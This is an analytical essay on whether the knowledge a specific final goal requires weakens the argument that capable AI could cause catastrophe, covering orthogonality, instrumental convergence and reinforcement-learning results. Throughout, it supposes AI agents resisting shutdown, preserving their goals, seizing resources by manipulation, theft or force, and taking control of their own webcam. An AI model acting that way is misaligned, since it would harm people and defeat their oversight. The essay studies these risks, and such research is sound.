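# Whether the cost of goal-specific knowledge weakens arguments for AI catastrophe

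## The catastrophe argument and where knowledge enters it

Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity even if no one is malicious. An AI system that is very good at achieving goals might have a goal that conflicts with human interests. It would then have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The argument usually assumes that a capable system could have almost any goal. Some goals seem to count against this assumption, because pursuing them requires knowledge that a good general understanding of the world does not provide. How much these goals matter depends on which step of the argument they affect.

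### Goals, plans and world models

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives the example that people do not usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Eating the chocolate is roughly the final goal, and driving to the supermarket is a subgoal. A person who learns that the chocolate is gone drops the subgoal but still wants chocolate as much as before.

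In that example, the person's world model changed. A world model is what an agent uses internally to predict the results of its actions. A planner uses a world model to choose actions whose predicted results rate highly by its goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes ordinary human planning as the standard case, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. He also counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a planner, though its world model covers only the game. The systems that worry him have what he calls strategic awareness. Their world models are broad enough to predict, for example, what would happen if the systems had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off.

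The stock example in this literature is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its world model covers steel, factories, markets and people, and it ranks every predicted future by the number of paperclips in it. On this picture, a count of happy people could replace the paperclip count without changing the rest of the system. Facts about steel and markets are general knowledge, which an AI can learn once and use for a wide range of final goals.

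A convergent subgoal is a means that helps with a wide range of final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a machine with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. His earlier *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a chess robot would also benefit from more resources, such as computing power and money for chess books and tutors, and so would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

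Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists five such subgoals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He thinks even a modest final goal can lead an agent to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring them to recheck that it has made 32, as long as this doesn't require giving up anything it values more. Many later writers group these subgoals under the term "power", roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

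### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in the same paper. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle" be combined with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has important qualifications. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent also needs processing power to connect its goal to its decisions. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal may not be easy in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligent part.

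Yudkowsky later distinguished a weak and a strong form of the claim in the *Orthogonality Thesis* entry on Arbital, an online reference work. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is that, because this problem is tractable, there is some possible agent that makes paperclips as its final goal. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective. Its only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal, and it could do that at least as well as people who were paid to make paperclips.

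The strong form allows goals to differ enormously in difficulty. Yudkowsky gives the example of making a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, come out as zero as often as possible. No payment would enable anyone to work out how to do that, and an agent with that final goal would be just as stuck. This is consistent with the strong form, because the difficulty lies in the goal itself and not in the agent's having it.

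Armstrong gives the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and he opens by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. For the remaining goals, he argues mainly by spelling out what a critic would have to believe. There would have to be some goal that no efficient real-world system could pursue. A human society that badly wanted to build such a system would have to fail even with a million years and huge resources, and so would every possible course of training or evolution.

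Armstrong has another argument, based on oracles, which are superintelligent systems that do nothing but answer questions about the world accurately. An AI of human ability with goal G could use an oracle to predict what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that is best for G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who thinks that no such superintelligence is possible must also think that oracles are impossible.

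This is persuasive when the oracle has the knowledge the agent needs. But an oracle with excellent information about factories and none about what G depends on would be a great help to a paperclip maker and little help to the agent with goal G.

### Could exist, no harder to build, likely

People discussing orthogonality tend to conflate three claims: that an agent with a given goal could exist, that it would be no harder to build than an agent with some other goal, and that people are likely to build it. For example, a full-size cathedral made of matchsticks could exist, but it would be harder to build than a stone one, and we shouldn't expect anyone to build it.

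The weak form is the claim about existence. One workable design would make it true, and the failure of any particular design does not count against it. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can have goals only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. An agent of that type could hardly have the final goal of creating huge diamonds in the world, but some other type might.

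The claim about building is comparative, and it covers both what the finished agent must learn and compute and what its designers must do to give it the goal. The strong form covers only the finished agent, and it leaves out the difficulty of the goal itself. Bostrom thinks the designers' task is harder for some goals than others, and that it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human-like values.

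What people are likely to build depends on who they are, what methods they use and what they want it for. Yudkowsky says explicitly that orthogonality has no bearing on what a researcher would want to make. Armstrong similarly thinks it is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the catastrophe argument runs as follows.

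1. People build and deploy highly capable agents that plan with broad world models.
2. Some of these agents have misaligned targets, meaning final goals or patterns of conduct that the people responsible for them would reject.
3. Those goals make convergent subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, useful to the agents.
4. The agents pursue these subgoals competently.
5. People lose control of the agents and do not regain it.

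Carlsmith's version has six premises, including that there will be strong incentives to build such systems and that the resulting loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the probability that all six would come true by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Premise 1 concerns technology and incentives and does not depend on orthogonality. Premise 2 depends on the weak form, which answers the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that its goals were bad. Müller and Cannon defend a version of that hope in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that fears of losing control rest on a notion of general intelligence, while orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve whatever goal one has. If so, the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two different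 senses.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. A paperclip maximiser can think about ethics and ask whether it should care about ecosystems instead. But it will answer according to its present goal, and switching would usually mean fewer paperclips. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal. He also leaves open some questions about objective moral truth.

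Even if Häggström is right, the weak form shows only that misaligned agents are possible, while premise 2 is a prediction that there will be some. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that, besides orthogonality, the argument requires that aligning an agent be hard, or at least that it be hard to know before deployment that one has succeeded. He is unsure that this is so. Carlsmith's corresponding premise is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that would. This comparison depends in part on how much an agent must learn to have a particular goal, since designers may more often miss goals that take more learning.

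Premise 3 requires only the weak form of orthogonality, because it concerns what would help with a goal, regardless of the resources needed to build or run an agent with that goal. The premise follows from the weak form, which allows for capable agents with a wide range of goals, together with Bostrom's observation that certain means serve nearly all of those goals.

Premise 4 needs more than the weak form, for two reasons. First, Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue a subgoal even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Second, the argument relies on something like the strong form, since an agent that was bad at gaining resources because of its peculiar final goal would be much less of a threat. One objection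 is that agents which value resources for their own sake will always outdo agents which want them only for paperclips. Yudkowsky answers in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that any competent agent must have mastered doing one thing on the way to another without spoiling the later steps, because this pattern of thought is so common.

Premise 5 depends on how far the agents go in seeking power and how well people can stop them, and the orthogonality thesis does not establish either. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

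Knowledge matters most directly to premise 4, because an agent can pursue a subgoal competently only if its world model covers the relevant part of the world. The paperclip example relies on the assumption that one world model will serve nearly any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of intelligence from values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument is about evolved creatures and does not automatically apply to an AI that learns from data its designers chose. But Bostrom had already granted part of it. He wrote that which knowledge is worth having depends on an agent's final goals and situation, and that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge when having it uses up resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part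 of its own brain.

Yudkowsky answers this kind of worry by arguing that a paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism even without innate curiosity about it, because it could see that physics helps with making things. This argument covers knowledge that is useful for many goals, but not knowledge that only one goal requires.

### A goal that turns on missing facts

In an early draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong proposed that the thesis should stand for theoretical agents until someone named a goal G and gave strong arguments that no efficient agent could have it. One candidate is the final goal of producing as much as possible of whichever chemical compound a hypothetical species of deep-sea worm would choose over every other as food. Suppose that nobody has ever kept these worms alive in a laboratory, and that the answer is not recorded anywhere and can't be deduced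 from general biology. A paperclip maximiser could start production at once, but an equally able AI with the worm goal would first have to catch worms, keep them alive and run feeding trials. It lacks goal-specific knowledge, which is knowledge needed to identify or achieve one final goal and of little use for most others. The knowledge cost is the ships, experiments and computing time that go into getting this knowledge.

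The example does not refute orthogonality. The worm agent could exist and, given time, could succeed, which is consistent with the weak form. The example is also consistent with the strong form as Yudkowsky words it, because people whom the aliens paid to make the compound would have to run the same trials. It does refute the looser idea that a capable system could pursue almost any final goal equally well, since one agent may be much further from its goal than another with the same general knowledge and planning skill.

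Whether this makes the worm agent any less dangerous depends partly on where the danger comes from. Tarsney distinguishes several routes to disaster. An AI might achieve a final goal that is itself ruinous, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might do the damage earlier, by taking power from people or by the means it uses to take it. Ignorance about worms plainly delays the agent in making the compound, but it is much less clear that it delays the agent in acquiring money, computers and ships, which it needs for its feeding trials anyway.

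The other question is whether the same handicap applies to aligned targets, the final goals or patterns of conduct that the people responsible for an AI would endorse. Human values are complicated, and much of what people value may not be written down anywhere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, thought that if orthogonality failed at all, it was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. In that case, the need for goal-specific knowledge would strengthen the catastrophe argument, because the goals people want an AI to have would be among those that require a lot of it.

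## How much knowledge a goal can demand beyond a general world model

A final goal can be hard for a well-informed agent to achieve for three reasons. The agent may not know what the goal refers to. It may know that but not how to achieve the goal. Or it may have every relevant fact and still be unable to compute a good plan in the time it has.

Someone who finds a wallet and wants to return it may not know whose it is or, even with a name, where the owner lives. More information would solve both problems. A courier who wants to deliver fifty parcels by the shortest route already has every address and a complete map, but there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, too many to compare one by one.

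The deep-sea worm goal is hard mainly because the agent doesn't know which compound the worms prefer. It might be a common sugar that factories already make by the tonne. If nobody had ever synthesised it, the agent would also have to learn how to make it. Planning the production run would probably be no harder than planning one for paperclips.

The strong form of orthogonality allows for difficulties that belong to the goal itself, and we can identify these using the Arbital entry's example of aliens who pay an agent to pursue a goal. If an agent paid to pursue the goal and an agent that has it as a final goal would both fail, the goal is simply hard and the strong form is not refuted. If the paid agent would succeed where the other fails, the strong form is false. This would happen, for example, if a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot about its own reasoning to keep it from noticing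 that paperclips are pointless and stopping. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot and could be much more capable.

### Hashes, diamonds and missing experiments

Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making the SHA-512 hash of a digitised state of the universe equal zero. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any digital file into a string of 512 ones and zeros, called a hash. The goal is well defined once someone has settled how to digitise the state of the universe, but an agent would have no realistic way to achieve it. The agent would need to know the exact state of everything, including its own hardware. A good approximate world model would not help, because changing a single digit of the file scrambles the whole hash. Even with perfect knowledge, the agent would struggle because SHA-512 is meant to allow no better method than trial and error,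 and each trial would have a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ of succeeding.

The strong form allows for failure at this goal and at another of Yudkowsky's examples, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The second goal is self-contradictory, so no amount of knowledge or computing power would help.

Turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond looks easy by comparison. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines this goal precisely. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the agent's score is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. People already know how to make diamond, and they would make much more of it if aliens paid them to.

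Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* supposes that the agent has unlimited computing power, so planning can't be the obstacle, but its programmers still face two problems. They may be wrong about what diamond ultimately consists of, since there could be something beneath quarks that physicists have not discovered. Even if they have the physics right, they may not know how to find diamonds inside the agent's world model.

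AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can have goals only about its own sensory data, shows how hard it can be to find the things a goal is about within a world model. Its world model is a collection of programs that predict its next sensor readings. One of these programs might contain a simulation of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in it. If the programmers instead told the agent to aim for pictures of diamonds on its webcam, it would do best by taking control of the webcam.

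The programmers could get round this by having the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. They could then count the diamonds directly in any future the agent considers. But real atoms are divisible. When the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe that contains the computer. A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had been six-proton nuclei all along. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and lists it as an open problem with no candidate formula.

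None of this refutes the strong form. AIXI-tl is only one design, and the strong form doesn't cover how hard it is for designers to give an agent a goal. But the payment test doesn't explain away the difficulty, because people paid to make diamond would not face it. They would carry on as before if they learned of a new layer of physics, and they could ask the aliens if they were unsure whether diamond made of carbon-14 counted. An agent that wants diamond for its own sake has no employer to ask. Its programmers might answer its questions, but a change in its picture of physics could also leave it unsure what counts as a programmer.

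If no agent could carry a diamond goal through such changes without becoming less capable, strong orthogonality would be false. Yudkowsky accepts that such a result would count against it. The excuse covers only the search for actions in the outside world, not any special difficulty an agent has in continuing to pursue the same goal. Nobody has shown that diamond makers must have this difficulty, but diamond is the only one of these examples that could threaten the strong form.

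A goal that depends on an experiment nobody has run is less of a threat. The entry describes the excuse in terms of computation, which fits the worm goal badly because the computation is easy but the data are missing. The agent still qualifies for the excuse under the payment test, though, since paid people would need the same feeding trials.

It is less clear how large a handicap would have to be to count against orthogonality. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser can be, say, 95 per cent as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had a stricter standard in mind, which requires the gap to shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thought orthogonality might fail this standard, for instance because a more complicated goal takes more room to store.

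### Why full generality is expensive

Yudkowsky also points to formulas for agents with enormous computing power that work with any goal plugged into them. He thinks anyone who rejects orthogonality must therefore claim that people can make such agents efficient for some goals and not for others. A critic could instead object that efficiency comes from giving up the freedom to plug in an arbitrary goal.

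An agent with this freedom has a goal that is separate from its world model and its planner. This separation requires it to acquire and keep information that its present goal does not need. A bus driver who drives one route every day needs to know the stops, junctions and usual traffic on that route. A taxi driver must learn the whole city, including many streets where no passenger will ever want to go. The bus driver may be lost if her employer changes the route, but until then her narrower knowledge is just as good for the job and took less effort to learn.

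Many AI systems are like the bus driver. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without building an explicit model of what each action does. If it learns a video game this way, it forms habits that work in that game. This saves the computing time needed to search through predicted futures before every move, but the system may never learn facts about the game that don't affect the score. If its designers then reward it for something else, its old habits may be useless, and it may not contain the information it needs to form new ones.

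Systems therefore range from those that fully separate goals from knowledge to those that do a single thing cheaply. Where designers end up in that range depends on how quickly costs rise with generality at the level of ability they need, and on how many different things they want done. A company that only wants to sort parcels has little reason to pay for a system that knows chemistry, but one that sells a single assistant to millions of customers with different requests has much more.

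This argument is about what people are likely to build. It implies that a capable AI may lack the knowledge for a new goal simply because it has never had a use for that knowledge. It doesn't challenge the weak form of orthogonality. It also doesn't favour some final goals over others, since a specialised paperclip maker and a specialised maker of worm food would both take fewer resources to build than an agent that could make either.

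### Goals that reuse an agent's concepts

Goals also differ in how long a description a particular agent needs. One way to make the strong form precise is to measure program length. On this reading, the shortest program for an agent with a given goal should be about as long as the shortest program for the intelligent part plus the shortest description of the goal.

A goal that reuses concepts the agent already has can take less information than that. Suppose an agent's world model contains a million concepts, including that of a paperclip. Its designers can pick out that concept with 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the agent had no such concept, they would have to explain wire, bending and sheets of paper, which might take thousands of bits.

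A standard way of assigning probabilities to programs halves a program's probability for each extra binary digit. If agents come about in roughly this way, they will tend to have goals that can be expressed briefly in their own concepts. Their goals would then depend partly on how they think, contrary to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis on this reading. Greater intelligence would still not push every agent towards the same goal, so the relation between intelligence and goals would be oblique, meaning between full independence and full convergence.

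How much extra knowledge a goal requires would also change as an agent learned more. The paperclip is a natural concept for a being about as intelligent as a human. An agent that thought mainly in terms of fundamental physics might find it awkward, and would face the same sort of problem as the diamond maximiser when its old concepts stopped matching its new ones.

Reading Yudkowsky's claim in terms of program length makes it stricter than his own wording. He claims that an agent with a given final goal has no extra difficulty working out how to achieve it, and a slightly longer program need not create any such difficulty. A few thousand digits are also very little compared with everything else an advanced agent has to store.

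The length of a goal's description is a poor guide to how much knowledge the goal requires. The worm goal can be described in one sentence, using concepts that any general agent would have, such as worm, food and preference. Finding out which compound the sentence refers to could still take years of experiments.

### Learning for one reward or for any reward

Reinforcement learning theory gives a rough estimate of how much extra practice generality requires in simple environments. In the basic setting, the environment has S possible states and A possible actions, and actions may have partly random results. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state. The learner practises in episodes with a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. It must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

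Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to finish practising before it receives a reward function. Their algorithm first learns a set of policies that together reach every state the learner has a reasonable chance of reaching. It then uses these policies to gather data, from which it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Once the learner receives a reward function, it plans with these estimates, without further practice.

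Apart from factors that depend on the horizon, learning for one known reward takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes, and learning for any reward takes on the order of S²A/ε². Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, explain that a learner that knows the reward needs fewer episodes because it can concentrate on transitions that lead to high reward, rather than learning every transition equally well. For each action, it only needs a good estimate of the average reward that will follow. A learner that doesn't know the reward needs the probability of each of the S states that might come next, because any of them could turn out to be the valuable one.

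In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, with ε = 0.1, learning for one known reward takes on the order of 1,000 × 10 / 0.01 episodes, or one million. Learning for any reward takes on the order of 1,000² × 10 / 0.01 episodes, or one billion.

The extra episodes let the learner handle any number of later rewards without gathering more data. Learning each goal separately, at a million episodes per goal, would take a billion episodes for 1,000 goals. In general, learning for any reward takes fewer episodes in total once there are more than roughly S goals. Jin and colleagues note that designers often need policies for many rewards, since they tend to adjust a reward by trial and error until the system behaves as they want.

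These figures are rough because they leave out constants and the horizon. They also apply only to a learner that discards its data after each goal, and one that reused its data would break even later. The guarantee for Jin and colleagues' algorithm also includes a term of order S⁴A/ε, which is far larger than a billion with these numbers and becomes unimportant only when ε is very small. But their lower bound, which applies to every algorithm, also grows with S².

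Even a learner that has prepared for any reward may know nothing about states that are hard to reach. Jin and colleagues let it ignore any state that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, which is one in two million with 1,000 states, a horizon of ten steps and ε = 0.1. Because the reward can't exceed 1 per step, missing such a state makes almost no difference to the expected total. But if the only goal is to reach that state, the learner may not know how, even though its policy counts as within ε of the best possible.

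The gap between the two kinds of learning disappears in linear environments, where each combination of state and action has d known features, and both the reward and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of those features. The learner doesn't have to visit every state, even if there are infinitely many, because states with similar features behave alike. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that learning takes on the order of d²/ε² episodes whether or not the learner knows the reward, again ignoring the horizon. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about a million episodes in either case.

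Generality still requires exploration. In the hardest linear environments, a learner that knows the reward also has to explore everything, so having a single goal doesn't reduce the exploration it needs. Neither setting is much like the world that a deployed AI system acts in, but the contrast suggests that the extra exploration needed for generality depends heavily on how much structure the environment has and whether the learner can use it.

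All of these bounds assume that the goal can be stated in terms of the learner's own states. Jin and colleagues define a reward as a function of the learner's states and actions, and in the linear setting the reward must also be a weighted sum of the known features. Suppose a learner's states record how much of a chemical is in a tank but not which chemical it is. Nobody can give this learner the worm goal, however long it has practised. The bounds therefore cover only the practice needed to learn how to achieve a goal. They assume that whoever writes the reward function has already settled what the goal refers to, and they don't include the time it takes to compute a plan.

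### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, in simple environments, an agent cannot become good at many goals without learning a world model.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

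The agent's failure rate δ is the largest proportion by which its probability of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

Now suppose that an agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. The theorem is that someone who sees only what the agent does when given different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

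|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the standard for sufficiently deep goals.

In the proof, the agent must return to state s and take action a many times, and it bets either that s′ will follow at most r times or that it will follow more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of the bets. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so as r rises, its choice switches at about the median number of times that s′ would follow. If the switch comes at 25 out of 50 trials, P, the probability that s′ follows, must be about a half.

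No similar result holds for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every such goal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

For a perfect agent with n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √[2P(1 − P) / 50]. If P is 0.5, the bound is 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If P is 0.01, the bound is smaller, about 0.02, but that is about twice P, so the estimate could be zero. For the bound to be 20% of P, as it is when P is 0.5, n would have to be 4,951.

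An agent can make these bets perfectly without knowing that a rare event is possible. An event with a probability of 0.01 has about a 60 per cent chance of never happening in fifty trials, so a perfect agent would bet that it happens at most r times, even when r is zero. It would make the same bets if the event were impossible. Other goals might bring out the difference, but Richens and colleagues conclude that there can be improbable transitions that an agent doesn't have to learn if its failure rate is above zero or the depth of its goals is limited.

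Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses simpler bets to obtain a bound that shrinks faster as n grows. In one bet, the agent chooses between the event happening on a single trial and the event failing to happen on n trials in a row. If the agent prefers the run of failures, the method estimates the event's probability as zero. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a perfect agent would prefer the run of failures until n reached 459.

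These results support the assumption that one world model can serve many goals. An agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a good deal about how its environment works. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can use an accurate model to pursue any well-defined objective without further data. But the theorem does not necessarily cover goals that need special knowledge, for two reasons.

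One reason is that a goal may depend on a rare event. Suppose the worms' tank has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. An agent could do fairly well at two-week tasks while treating the tank as safe, because the tank would last two weeks about 87 per cent of the time. If its goal required the tank to last a thousand days, the chance of success would be less than 1 in 20,000, and an agent that didn't know about the risk would see no reason to build a better tank.

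The other reason is that the theorem sets a very demanding standard of competence. The standard covers all goals up to a certain depth, including goals about worms. If the worms reliably chose the same compound, their choice would not be a rare event, and an agent meeting the standard would have to know about it. So an AI that knows about steel and markets but not about worms is not a general agent in the theorem's sense, even if most people would call it one.

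An experiment by Richens and colleagues shows how such an agent can arise. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to only some of the states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents, and then tried to recover the world model from each agent's behaviour. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4 per cent, much as the theorem would suggest. But every agent they tested failed completely at some goals at every depth, so an agent can have a good model on the whole and still be useless for particular goals. The environment was tiny, and an average over its 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state could hide large errors in a few of them.

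The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. Cifuentes drops this assumption and also allows agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without knowing it, but to choose well between such goals, it must have information about the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An AI that had learned only to produce certain sensor readings could therefore do so very well and still not know the hidden facts that another goal depends on.

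When agents can't feasibly learn a good model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect that they will have to do some of their learning as they go, at whatever speed the environment allows. The worm agent could not run its feeding trials faster than the worms eat.

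## The reply that dangerous subgoals need only general knowledge

While its feeding trials run, the worm agent has plenty of work that has nothing to do with what the worms like to eat. It has to pay for the ship, keep its computers running and make sure that nobody switches it off before the results come in. This suggests a reply to anyone who takes comfort in the agent's ignorance:

- The harm comes from what an agent does to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
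- An agent needs only general knowledge to do these things competently.
- An agent capable enough to cause a catastrophe has that knowledge, whatever its final goal.
- An agent that lacks goal-specific knowledge still has a reason to do these things.

If all of this is true, an agent's ignorance about its final goal does not make it safe.

Early versions of the catastrophe argument already attributed the harm to subgoals. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote. They expect the machine to want the resources that people depend on, and to see people as a threat because they would object. The machine starts without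 a proof, the one thing its goal requires, but they don't think this makes it any safer.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives an example of why general knowledge might be enough. A traveller on a distant planet finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. She can guess that someone built them to move materials and energy, even if she doesn't know what the builders were making. Plans for making diamonds and paperclips could begin with the same mines, pipes and power lines, and differ only later. An agent may therefore need most of its goal-specific knowledge only towards the end of its plan, after it has done the dangerous part.

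The premise about capable agents rests on the fact that general knowledge is worth acquiring for almost any goal. The worm agent could not run its trials without knowing how to charter a ship, hire a crew and keep its accounts. If it knew too little to gather resources, it could not find out what the worms eat. Highly specialised systems may lack this general knowledge, but the catastrophe argument is about agents that plan with broad world models.

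The premise about motive assumes that these subgoals help with most final goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts this for the subgoal of preserving one's desires, but not for every subgoal on Bostrom's list.

### What each subgoal requires an agent to know

*Rational agents have universal drives* sorts the subgoals into self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement. Bostrom's list of five is similar, but has separate items for preserving final goals and developing technology. Some of these subgoals depend much less on the final goal than others.

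To keep running, an agent has to know what could stop it. The precautions in *Rational agents have universal drives* include strengthening hardware, keeping copies of data in different places, securing computers against intruders and detecting deception. These require knowledge of machines, networks and people, but not of worms. The agent must also know something about itself. As Arbital points out, an agent won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more with more computing power. A system could also learn to seek computing power without this understanding, if its programmers gave it more, its results improved, and training then reinforced whatever behaviour had led to the upgrade.

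To preserve its final goal, an agent needs to know how the goal is stored and what might alter it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, notes that designers may leave a goal buried in complicated code, so an agent must work out exactly what its goal is before rewriting itself. The worm agent can preserve its goal without knowing which compound the worms prefer, because it only has to protect the description "whatever these worms would choose". Preserving the goal is harder for the diamond maximiser, because a new theory of physics could leave it unsure what its description refers to.

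Bostrom and Omohundro also allow that an agent might delete part of its goal if that part used a lot of memory and was unlikely to affect any decision. The agent would need to know a good deal about its goal to identify such parts. A mistake would change what the agent was aiming for, but would not make it any worse at gathering resources.

Some improvements in reasoning, such as faster hardware or fewer mistakes in estimating probabilities, would benefit almost any agent, but others depend on the agent's goal. When the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* makes itself more efficient, it works on its chess search algorithms, which would be useless to a paperclip maker. Omohundro thinks an agent should divide its resources so that a little more of them would be equally useful in every part of the system. The worm agent would struggle to apply this rule, because it can't tell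 how much to devote to chemistry until it knows whether the compound is a common sugar or something nobody has ever synthesised.

Technology divides in a similar way. Cheaper energy helps with almost everything, but few goals require a process for making one rare compound. Bostrom adds that new technology has downsides, including the effort of learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has good reason to start with the technology that has the most uses.

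To acquire resources, an agent needs to know what is valuable, who has it and how to get it by trade, manipulation, theft or force. It must also be able to turn what it gets into something that serves its goal. Bostrom thinks mature technology would make this possible for almost any goal, because it could process matter and energy into nearly anything. Tarsney is more cautious and says it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that resources help with every end. Money is useful to the worm agent only if there are ships for hire and someone knows how to keep the worms alive.

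The reply is therefore most convincing for staying in operation and acquiring resources, which are also the subgoals the catastrophe argument mainly relies on. It would matter much less to that argument if an agent were bad at choosing between chemistry and marine biology.

### How ignorance can add to the motive

The chess robot wanted money, a general resource, partly to buy goal-specific knowledge in the form of chess books and tutoring. This suggests that ignorance can give an agent more reason to gather resources than it would have if it already knew everything relevant to its goal. That claim is stronger than the reply needs.

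The standard measure here is the value of information, which Bostrom describes as the difference between what an agent can expect from its best decision with the information and from its best decision without it. Suppose that the worms' favourite is one of fifty compounds, all equally likely, and that the agent gets one attempt at making it. A guess would succeed with probability 0.02. A feeding trial that identified the compound for certain would raise that probability by 0.98, to 1, if the agent could then make the compound without fail. A cruder trial that ruled out half the candidates would raise it by only 0.02, to 0.04. Neither trial has any value to an agent that already knows the compound, because the result could not change what it does.

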